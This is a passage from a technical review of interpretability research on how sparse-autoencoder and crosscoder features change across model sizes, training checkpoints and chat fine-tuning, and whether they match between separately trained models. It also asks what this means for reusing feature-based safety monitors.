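This design avoids having two dictionaries split the same feature differently, but the dictionary can only contain features that the largest model has. It would miss features found only in the smaller models, as well as earlier, coarser versions of the largest model's features.

The jump may also reflect the quality of the rotation. One measure of its quality compares how similar the questions are to one another before and after the switch between models. It was only 0.34 for the smallest model, rose sharply from the 410-million-parameter model onward, and passed 0.95 in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. So the concepts appeared at about the size where the dictionary began to fit the model better. The smaller models might have represented the same concepts in an arrangement that a rotation could not align. (A second measure, less sensitive to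 local detail, stayed above 0.90 at every size.)

Allowing only one active latent could then have made a gradual change look abrupt. For example, if a general latent has a value of 1.0 on physics questions, and the physics latent's value rises with model size from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, the physics latent would be active only in the fourth model. The smaller models might already represent physics quite well, but not strongly enough for the physics latent's value to exceed the general latent's.

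The subject labels are also loose. Only three latents counted towards history, described as "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". With so few latents, a large jump is unsurprising. Some latents counted towards several subjects, such as one for "Natural Phenomena and Processes" that counted towards biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, so the similar jumps in those subjects are not independent evidence.

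Studies of other small models also make a universal threshold unlikely. Leask and colleagues' latent for Albert Einstein came from GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, so small models can apparently represent some specific subjects. Training a new readout for each subject in each Pythia model would make the comparison fairer. If the readouts for physics also failed in models with up to 160 million parameters and worked at 410 million, the case for a real threshold would be much stronger.

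### Dictionary width and model size

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on a series of OpenAI models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. With 32 active latents per token, SAEs on larger models needed a wider dictionary, meaning more total latents, to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

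One would expect this if larger models had more features. However, the number of active latents stayed at 32, and a larger model may also represent more properties of the same token at once. In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, six latents were enough with two active at a time. If a larger model also represents three sizes, it has nine features. An SAE with only two active latents could no longer use a separate latent for each feature, because that would require three to be active at a time. It could instead use nine latents for the combinations of colour and shape and three for the sizes, for a total of 12. The number of latents would then double even though the number of features rose by only half.

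Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-4 show how strongly the number of active latents matters. They fitted the error of an SAE with *n* latents, *k* of them active, with the formula

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Here an error of 1 is as bad as always predicting the average activation. At *k* = 32, the second term is about 0.20, and adding latents would not remove it. The first term falls as $n^{-0.16}$, so halving it takes about 71 times as many latents, compared with about 23 times as many at *k* = 128. If 32 latents are a tighter restriction for a larger model, that could explain some of the slower improvement.

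Part of the error may come from activations that have no sparse structure. Gao and colleagues suggest that such noise could explain why some error remains however wide the dictionary is. If larger models have more of this noise, they will need more latents to reach the same error, even if they don't have more features. The experiment is therefore useful for estimating how many latents are needed to study larger models, but it doesn't measure how many features those models have.

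The dictionaries are also likely to differ in quality. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They also say that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. If a feature has a latent in a small model's dictionary but not in a large model's, the large model's dictionary may have missed it.

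Giving the larger model a wider dictionary introduces another problem. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examined 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from about 65,000 to 1 million. Average sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent activates on texts similar to those that activate it, fell as the dictionaries got wider. A researcher who gave a larger model a wider dictionary might therefore find that its latents responded to fewer of the expected texts, and mistake this effect of dictionary width for refinement.

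Keeping the width fixed has the opposite drawback. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ten models, including seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with an average of 20 active per token. Each latent also had a learned number that reflected how long its activity persisted through a text. Latents in larger models tended to persist longer. Within Pythia, the rank correlation between model size and median persistence was 0.893, the same as if one model were two places out of order.

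One suggested explanation is that larger models have more capacity to track long passages and devote more features to them. The fixed dictionary width could also contribute. It gave about 21 latents for each dimension of the smallest model's activations but only about three for each dimension of the largest model's. If the largest model has more features, its dictionary has to leave more of them out or group them together. A latent for a whole topic would stay active longer than a latent for one phrase, so grouping could make latents more persistent even if the models' own features lasted equally long.

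Varying the dictionary width for each model would help separate these explanations. If the models still differed at every width, and by more than retrained dictionaries of the same model differ from each other, the dictionaries would be a much less likely cause.

### Features shared between languages

Some features may become more general as models grow. In an experiment Anthropic reported in 2025, researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language. These triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Sharing between languages increased with model size, and the proportion of shared features was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

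This looks like merging, with one feature for largeness replacing separate English, French and Chinese versions. Merging could save parameters, since representing 1,000 concepts separately in three languages takes 3,000 features, while 1,000 shared concepts and three language features take only 1,003. The merging would be incomplete, because the model must still represent the language somewhere to answer in the right one.

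However, the shared proportion can be larger in the large model without any features merging. Suppose the small model has 80 language-specific features and 20 shared ones. The large model might keep all of these and add 60 more shared features, which would raise the shared proportion from 20% to 50%. To distinguish addition from merging, researchers would have to check whether the small model's language-specific features have counterparts in the large one.

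Dictionary width could also affect the result, because a wide dictionary may learn combinations such as "large in English", just as it may learn "blue square". If the small model's dictionary were wider relative to the number of features it had to cover, it might contain more of these combinations, which would make the model seem to share fewer features between languages.

The number of latents active on each text can also distort such comparisons. An informal study posted on the forum LessWrong, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, compared GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B, which has about 70 times as many parameters. It used texts that expressed the same idea in different forms, such as mathematical symbols and ordinary prose. The 20 most active latents overlapped by 19% between forms in GPT-2 Small and by 60% in Gemma. On its own, this difference would suggest that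 the larger model represents ideas more abstractly.

But a typical text activated about 1% of the latents in GPT-2 Small's dictionaries and between 7% and 38% of those in Gemma's. Texts on different topics were also much more similar in Gemma, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.14. Much of the overlap may therefore come from latents that are active on almost every text. The two models also belong to different families and have dictionaries from different sources, so we can't conclude from this comparison that size was responsible. Subtracting the overlap between unrelated texts would give a better estimate of how much the model shares between different ways of saying the same thing.

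Sharing between languages and neuron splitting may both occur in the same model. Elhage and colleagues found the neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans in early layers, which seem to determine a token's meaning in context. Neurons in middle layers more often responded to abstract ideas. A larger model could therefore make finer distinctions between words in its early layers while using more general concepts in later ones. If so, a detector moved to a larger model could fail in different ways depending on the layer. A detector for one German word might still work in an early layer, while a detector for a concept in German text might start responding to the same concept in French in a later layer.

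## Comparisons of one model at different stages of training

Researchers can use checkpoints from a single training run to follow individual features as a model learns, which they cannot do by comparing small and large models. But if they trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint, they would again have to match latents between dictionaries. Recent studies therefore use crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024.

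### One set of latents for every checkpoint

A crosscoder reads the activations of several checkpoints on the same text and describes them all with one set of latents. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, define it as follows:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^{\text{enc},\theta} a^\theta(x) + b^{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

$$\hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^{\text{dec},\theta} f(x) + b^{\text{dec},\theta}$$

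Here $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation of checkpoint θ on token *x*. Each checkpoint has its own encoder, but the crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs before deciding which latents are active. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, so latent *i* can have a different direction, $d_i^\theta$, in each one. Training minimises

$$L(x) = \sum_\theta \lVert a^\theta(x) - \hat{a}^\theta(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\theta \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^\theta \rVert\big)$$

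The function Ω is zero at zero and grows from there. If it simply returns its input, the second term is an L1 penalty.

The directions can have any length, unlike in many SAEs. If a checkpoint does not represent a property, a nonzero direction there would worsen the reconstruction and raise the penalty, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The length of each direction, or its decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly that checkpoint represents the property.

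Suppose a model doesn't represent plural nouns at checkpoint A. At B it represents them with strength 1, and at C with strength 2, in a direction 60 degrees away from B's. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes, one latent with a value of 1 on plural nouns would have these decoder norms:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Angle from B's direction | – | 0° | 60° |

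A researcher could see that the feature appeared between A and B, then strengthened and rotated. A detector that still used B's direction would measure 2 × cos 60° = 1 at C, half the feature's new strength.

The crosscoder could also use two latents, both active on plural nouns, with norms of 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 2. The reconstruction would be just as good and the penalty would again be Ω(1) + Ω(2), but it would look as if one feature had vanished after B and another had replaced it. The loss doesn't directly discourage this. It takes an extra latent, but that matters less in a wide dictionary, which has latents to spare.

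### When features form

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the end of training at step 143,000. Each step covers about 2 million tokens.

They first checked that decoder norms track the presence of a feature. For each latent in a small crosscoder, they trained a linear probe on every checkpoint to predict when the latent would be active. The probe's error was lower where the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87. The norms are therefore a good guide to whether a linear probe can detect the feature, but not to whether the model uses it.

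Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were already present at random initialization, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. These are probably like the latents that Bricken and colleagues found in a model with scrambled weights. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Some of these formed abruptly and others gradually.

Loss had already fallen a long way by step 1,000. Ge and colleagues attribute this to simple statistics, because by then the models had nearly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. They also estimated the share of the activation space's dimensions that the latents occupied. It fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% in the smaller model. They suggest that the initial features were squeezed together to make room for the new ones.

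Most features that formed during training lasted. Ge and colleagues counted a latent as present at a checkpoint if its norm there was above 0.3, and most latents were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints come at step 1,000 or later, so a latent that first appeared at step 1,000 could be absent from at most one of them and still pass 60%.

Their directions were less stable. For most latents, the directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular, though this may not mean much, since many of these latents barely existed before then. After step 1,000 the directions kept rotating, but slowly enough that the final ones still resembled the early ones. To keep a monitor working throughout training, a team would need to update the monitor's direction, which a crosscoder supplies for each checkpoint it covers.

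More complex features tended to form later. In the larger model, latents that respond to the previous token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, which respond when a sequence of tokens starts to repeat and help to predict what comes next, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The general trend was weaker, with a correlation of 0.31 between the complexity of 100 latents from the smaller model, as rated by Claude Sonnet 4, and the time of their peak. Complexity therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in when they peaked.

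Ge and colleagues also tested whether the model used these features. They estimated each latent's effect on several tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk", then removed the latents with the largest effects. Removing a few tens of latents disrupted subject–verb agreement, and keeping only a few tens preserved it. In a harder task, where the model had to work out which of two people received something, removing the top latents badly hurt performance, but keeping only those latents did not preserve it. The latents that mattered most also changed during training. Three latents that mark phrases such as "near the desk" each had the largest effect on agreement at a different stage.

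### New features or finer versions of old ones

Some of these latents look like refinements, though there are only a handful of examples, all from the agreement task. One latent responds to plural nouns, and another specialises in plural nouns that are subjects. Two others mark the end of phrases like "near the desk", one more accurately than the other.

A few apparent replacements were closer to the two-latent case described earlier. Ge and colleagues found three latents for long passages of repeated text, each present only during its own stretch of training, with sharp boundaries between them. They then searched for latents with similar directions in crosscoders of different widths. Wider crosscoders had more of these latents in total, but almost exactly one was present at each checkpoint after step 2,000. The model therefore seems to have kept representing the property, while the crosscoder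 used different latents for it at different stages of training.

The researchers think the feature's activation pattern may have changed slightly over time, which would explain why the crosscoder used separate latents. Such a change would be a mild form of refinement. But the loss doesn't penalise using separate latents, so a wide crosscoder might do this even for very small changes.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) studied how features affect grammar in models with about 1 billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed sharply, and mostly compared three at a time. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents.

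For each latent and checkpoint, they estimated how much setting the latent to zero would shift the model from the right verb towards the wrong one. They then divided each effect's absolute size by the total across the three checkpoints. Effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for instance, would give shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. These are some of the results for Pythia, with checkpoints labelled by the number of training tokens:

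| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Man", usually as a singular noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early latents often responded to particular tokens, and later ones to grammatical categories. This is the opposite of feature splitting, where specific latents replace general ones. New latents also kept becoming important after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy on the agreement tasks had already passed 90% and hardly changed afterwards. A model's test scores could therefore stay the same while the features behind them were still changing.

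However, a latent's low share of an effect does not show that the model lacks the feature. The "man" latent has almost no effect at 4 billion tokens but a large share before and after. It would be odd for the model to unlearn the word and then relearn it, so the agreement task probably stopped depending on that latent for a while. The preposition latent's share of 0.99 also does not mean that the model had no feature for prepositions at 4 billion tokens. In addition, the effects are estimated from gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates do not guarantee a causal relationship.

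BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, showed signs of merging. At 6 billion tokens, some important latents worked in only one language, such as one for the main verb in English. By 341 billion tokens, the ten most important latents for different languages overlapped more, especially for languages written in the Latin alphabet. The overlap involving Hindi came mostly from punctuation.

This fits Anthropic's finding that larger models share more features between languages, and it comes from a single model over time. But it does not show that particular French and English features merged. A latent for relative pronouns such as "que" and "who" had nearly equal shares at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, so any merger that produced it had probably happened by 6 billion tokens. The growing overlap could also come from new shared features, or from the model relying more on existing shared features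 for these tasks.

The evidence suggests that training adds features and sometimes refines or generalises them, but it doesn't show how common each change is. Decoder norms alone can't separate additions from refinements, because a latent for a new distinction within an old property also has a norm that rises from zero. For each late latent, researchers could check whether an earlier latent was already active on nearly all the same tokens. If one was, the late latent is more likely to be a refinement than an addition, and readouts trained on the earlier checkpoints could confirm this.

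### The order in which models acquire skills

Each of these crosscoders follows a single training run, so it can't show whether a model of another size would go through the same stages. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the order in which models learn tasks. They gave models 53 simple tasks, such as making a noun plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that combine simpler ones, such as translating a word and then capitalising it. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

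Their main comparison covers ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and uses a threshold of 80%. Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, with 1 meaning identical. The averages for the two groups below are calculated from the individual correlations they report, with OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 counted as separate families.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Mean correlation | Range |
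|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10 | 0.82 | 0.72–0.93 |
| Different families | 35 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.93 |

On average, belonging to the same family made almost no difference to how closely two models' orders correlated. Similar size may matter more. The order for OLMo-2 1B correlated at 0.92 with the order for Pythia 1.4B, but at only 0.72 with the order for OLMo-2 13B.

These correlations depend heavily on the definition of acquiring a task. When Liu and colleagues instead defined it as reaching 50% or 80% of a model's own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They suggest that this definition is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task.

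Tasks that models never learn could also raise the correlations under a fixed threshold, because Liu and colleagues tied all such tasks for last place. If two models learned the same five of ten tasks in unrelated orders and never learned the other five, their rank correlation would still average 0.86, because the same five tasks would be tied for last in both rankings. Some of the consistency may therefore reflect which skills models acquire rather than the order in which they acquire them.

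In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task came no earlier than either of its parts, as expected. It came before one part in 19 comparisons and before both in 3. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, but the turning point Ge and colleagues found in Pythia came after only about 2 billion, so most of the early formation of features would fall before the first checkpoint with any training.

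Even if models always learned tasks in the same order, that would be weaker evidence for reuse than finding the same features. On the task of capitalising a single letter, one model might memorise the 26 pairs of letters, while another might have a general feature for capitalisation. Both could learn the task at the same time, but a monitor built on the second model's feature would have nothing to match in the first. Models may also learn tasks in a similar order because some tasks are easier or more common in any large collection of text. The quantization model predicts roughly this, but a shared order doesn't show how each model represents what it has learned.

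Liu and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. For most models, they represented each task by a vector, the average activation at the end of prompts that the model answered correctly. Combined tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves, so the researchers could use the vectors to predict a task's curve from those of other tasks. These predictions explained on average 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. Each prediction used vectors from only one model, so the result links a model's representations to its own learning but doesn't show that two models share features.

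### Features that chat training seemed to create

Crosscoders can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further for a particular purpose. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the version fine-tuned for conversation. Earlier work had sorted latents by comparing their decoder norms in the two models:

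$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means that the latent's norms in the base and chat models are equal, and 1 means that the latent has no direction in the base model. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty had 3,176 latents with values above 0.9. Most of these were not features that chat training had created, although they seemed to be.

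One cause was shrinkage. Suppose both models represent a property in the same direction, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. For a true strength *s*, the crosscoder chooses the reconstructed strength *r* that minimises

$$(s-r)^2 + \lambda r$$

This gives *r* = *s* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the reconstructed strength is 0.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so Δ is 1, although the true strengths would give 0.8.

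The other cause was that the L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent with a norm of 1 in both models as for two latents that each have a norm of 1 in only one model. This is also why a crosscoder can divide a feature's history between latents. Minder and colleagues found pairs in which one latent appeared unique to the chat model and the other to the base model, although their directions were identical.

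To detect both problems, they measured how much of a latent's chat direction was present in each model's activations. For each model, they found the scale β that best fits the latent's contribution to that model's activations $h(x)$:

$$\beta = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h(x) \rVert^2$$

They then divided the base model's β by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, ignoring any overlap with other features, the two β values are 0.8 and 2, so the ratio is 0.4, which is the base model's correct relative strength. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its errors shows which of the two problems is responsible.

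The fix was to change the penalty. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest latents across a batch, ranking each by its value times its combined decoder norms. This puts no direct pressure on a small norm to reach zero. It also discourages duplicates, since two latents for one property would take up two of the limited places. In this crosscoder, most latents that looked unique to the chat model passed the test. Minder and colleagues found similar artefacts and improvements in Llama 3 chat models.

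The remaining latents were plausible products of chat training. Several concerned refusals, including one for requests for harmful instructions and another for stereotypes. One activated when the user stated something false. Another activated on questions about personal experience, and was more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?"

To test whether these latents mattered, the researchers added their contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the predictions with the real chat model's. They split the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder into two halves by Δ. Near the start of a response, the higher-Δ half closed 50% of the gap in predictions, while the other half closed only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the higher-Δ half did no better than the other.

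But over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part they captured. Minder and colleagues also could not tell whether a surviving latent was a new feature or an old one that had become active on different text. Their test checks only for the chat model's direction, so it could miss a property that the base model stores in another direction.

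The pre-training results from Bayazit and colleagues may contain the same L1 artefacts, because they also used an L1 penalty. Some latents that seem specific to one checkpoint may really be weaker or divided versions of features that other checkpoints share. The study's measure of importance doesn't rule this out, because a latent whose decoder norm is zero at a checkpoint can't have any effect there.

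### Whether training replaces features abruptly

None of these studies clearly shows a new set of features abruptly replacing an established one. The closest case is the turning point around step 1,000 in Pythia, but the initial features faded gradually, and the model had learned little beyond simple statistics by then. This turning point is better described as the start of feature learning than as the replacement of mature features.

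Sawmya and colleagues reported a more dramatic change in Pythia 12B. They measured the share of academic concepts that were active at each of 25 checkpoints. This share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. They suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features or that training may have temporarily become less effective. But they trained their SAE only on the final checkpoint, so the dip could also have occurred because feature directions were still rotating, as Ge and colleagues found in other Pythia models. Training a crosscoder on the checkpoints around the dip would be a better way to test these explanations.

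Wide spacing between checkpoints could hide some replacements. In the second half of training, Ge and colleagues' checkpoints were nearly 14,000 steps apart, or roughly 28 billion tokens. A feature that formed and disappeared within one of these gaps would not appear in any checkpoint. The gaps are much larger in Bayazit and colleagues' study, where about 99% of training in both Pythia and OLMo fell between the last two checkpoints selected. Comparisons before and after fine-tuning have no intermediate checkpoints.

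A lasting replacement is harder to miss. If many features had disappeared for good between two checkpoints, their latents would be present at the first and absent at the second, however quickly the change happened. Ge and colleagues found that most latents persisted, which is fairly good evidence against a wholesale replacement after step 1,000 in the layers they studied, though a few features could still have been replaced. Such a replacement could even look like a rotation in a crosscoder, because an old and a new feature that are active on the same tokens can share a latent. The latents rotated slowly on average, but a few could have turned suddenly. If a monitor depends on a feature, a team could check the direction of that feature's latent at each available checkpoint and train a new readout wherever the direction jumps.

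## Matching individual features between separately trained models

Unlike checkpoints from one training run, models that start from different random weights share no training history. To find out whether they share a feature, researchers look for a unit in each model that does the same job. A failed search is hard to interpret, because nobody has a full list of either model's features. Small networks trained on mathematical tasks are an exception, since researchers can sometimes work out exactly how the networks compute their answers.

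### Networks with a known solution

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two elements of a group and output the result of combining them. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. One example is the numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. Another is the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

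For addition modulo 113, the networks turn each number *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/113. The whole number *k* sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as *a* runs through all 113 numbers. The network adds the angles for *a* and *b*, then gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

This is 1 for the right answer. With a single value of *k*, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, but the networks add the scores for several values of *k*, and the closest wrong answers are different for each value.

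Any of 56 values of *k* works. If two networks each used five chosen at random, they would share none about 61% of the time. A feature based on *k* = 3 is uncorrelated with one based on *k* = 5 over the 113 numbers. A researcher who matched features by their activations could therefore conclude that two networks had nothing in common, even though both used the same algorithm.

For other groups, the networks use matrices instead of angles. They look up a matrix for each of the two elements, multiply the matrices, and compare the product with each possible answer. Mathematicians have worked out the basic sets of matrices that each group allows, so the researchers could check which sets a network had learned. One network trained on the reorderings used two sets, one that records only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps and another made up of four-by-four matrices. When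 the researchers removed the four-by-four products from the network's activations, its loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four random starts for each. All the networks used the same algorithm, but they differed in which sets of matrices they learned, how many, and in what order. In a further 50 networks trained on a permutation group, the most common sets were the one that records whether a permutation is odd or even and one of the two four-by-four sets. Other sets appeared less often, and the only six-by-six set never appeared.

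The researchers call it weak universality when networks draw on the same family of solutions, and strong universality when they learn the same features. Their results support the weak form and count against the strong one. A detector for a *k* = 3 feature would fail on a network that used only *k* = 5. But a team that knew the family of solutions could quickly build a new detector.

Even the family of solutions can vary between networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) notes that later work on toy tasks, including a study of modular addition by Zhong and colleagues, found that networks can solve the same task with more than one algorithm. However, these tasks have several solutions that work about equally well, and predicting text may leave less freedom. For example, representing Arabic script helps a language model predict Arabic text, whatever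 its starting weights.

### Matching by activation correlation

In language models, researchers usually match units by activation correlation. For unit *i* in one model and unit *j* in the other, this is

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\text{mean}\big[(u_i - \bar u_i)(v_j - \bar v_j)\big]}{s_i\, s_j}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the two units' activations on a token, the bars mark their averages over all tokens, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their standard deviations. The unit *j* with the highest correlation is the best match for *i*. The method requires both models' activations on the same tokens, so most studies compare models that share a tokenizer. The highest of many thousands of correlations will be above zero by chance, so it should be compared with a baseline.

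Bricken and colleagues matched latents between two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, using a separate SAE for each. Latents in the first model had a median correlation of 0.72 with their best match in the second. For neurons, the median was 0.46, so the latents are more reproducible than the neurons.

Two latents that are active on the same tokens might still have different effects. In a one-layer model, each latent has an output weight for every possible next token that sets how much the latent raises or lowers that token's score. The two models' Arabic-script latents had an activation correlation of 0.91 but an output-weight correlation of only 0.23.

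The most extreme case was a pair of latents that respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "pone.0082392". Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights were negatively correlated. Both latents strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, the only token with a large weight in both models. The negative correlation came from small weights on thousands of other tokens. Those weights may hardly matter, because the rest of the model already makes such tokens very unlikely after "pone".

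For a fairer comparison, Bricken and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens that occur in the text by multiplying each latent's activation by its output weight for the next token. Latents with similar activations usually had similar results on this measure too, so activation correlation seems to be a good guide to a latent's useful effects in these models. It may be a worse guide in deeper models, where later layers can use the same information in different ways.

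### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds. They kept the architecture and training data the same to give neurons the best chance of recurring. The number that matched is therefore a rough upper limit on how many we should expect to match in models that differ more.

For each neuron in one model, they found its best match in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons and found the best match again. The mixtures contain much the same information, but no mixture has the special role that a single neuron might have. They averaged the difference over the other models *m*:

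$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_m \left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{\,m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\right)$$

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, while acknowledging that there is no principled threshold. Excess correlation is how much more strongly a neuron correlates with its best match in other models than with the best-matching random mixture of those models' neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or just over 1%. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia 160M and GPT-2 Small are similar in size, so size can't fully explain the difference.

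Most of the few universal neurons had clear meanings. Many responded to a single word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Other universal neurons responded to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical category, or a topic such as places in Canada. If a neuron had a close match in one of the other models, it usually had one in all of them.

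*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) analyzed five GPT-2 models and found that over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at later ones. Removing universal neurons significantly increased the models' loss.

Models can also have neurons with similar roles at similar depths, even if most of their individual neurons don't match. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that raise the probability of a particular group of tokens, such as years, become common after the halfway point of GPT-2 Medium. In the last few layers, neurons that suppress particular groups of tokens largely replace them. All five models showed this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters mostly showed it too. This resembles weak universality in the group networks.

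The models could have many features in common even though few of their neurons are universal, because features in superposition don't need their own neurons. SAEs may be able to find such features.

### Latents in a Transformer and in Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE latents in two kinds of language model. Pythia 160M is a Transformer, the standard design, in which each token can draw directly on earlier tokens. Mamba, with 130 million parameters, instead summarises earlier text in a running state that it updates at every token. Both models used the same tokenizer and trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

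The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of each model. For each Pythia latent, they used a million tokens to look for the best match among all of Mamba's latents. They repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from another random seed, and with a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia model.

| Where they looked for matches for Pythia's latents | Mean best correlation |
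|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

The Mamba result falls 0.26 short of a perfect match, but 0.19 of that shortfall remains when both sets of SAEs are trained on the same model. Retraining the model adds 0.05, and changing its architecture adds only 0.02. The effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12. Each latent had twice as many possible matches in Mamba, so a high correlation was more likely to occur by chance.

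Individual neurons showed almost no sign of similarity between the two architectures, but more than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matching latents tended to be at similar relative depths. For example, a latent in layer 4 of Pythia would most likely match one around layer 8 of Mamba.

The closest matches were mostly simple latents that respond to one token, such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More complex latents typically had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.8 with their best match. Wang and colleagues suggest that two such latents can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples. Latents that GPT-4o rated as more complex tended to have lower correlations, both for Mamba and for the retrained Pythia model.

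This makes the average less encouraging for reuse, because a safety monitor would more likely track a complex property, such as deception, than a punctuation mark. Matches between single-token latents are also weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing. Bricken and colleagues found such latents even in a model whose weights they had scrambled, so some close matches may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the models learned.

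A shared feature can also appear in a different place. Wang and colleagues found that both models have similar circuits for continuing repeated sequences, but Mamba often writes information about a token into its running state one token later. A monitor that reads Mamba's state at the original token could therefore miss that information.

### What researchers remove before scoring

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several pairs of Transformers, including two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Gemma 2. They expected only some latents to have counterparts, and asked whether those latents are arranged similarly in both models. For example, if the latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" have similar directions in one model, do their counterparts have similar directions in the other?

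They first paired each latent with its most correlated counterpart, then removed many of the pairs:

- pairs that responded most strongly to spaces, punctuation, line breaks or markers for the end of a text
- pairs whose five most strongly activating tokens had no keyword in common
- pairs in which several latents had the same counterpart
- pairs with a correlation below 0.1

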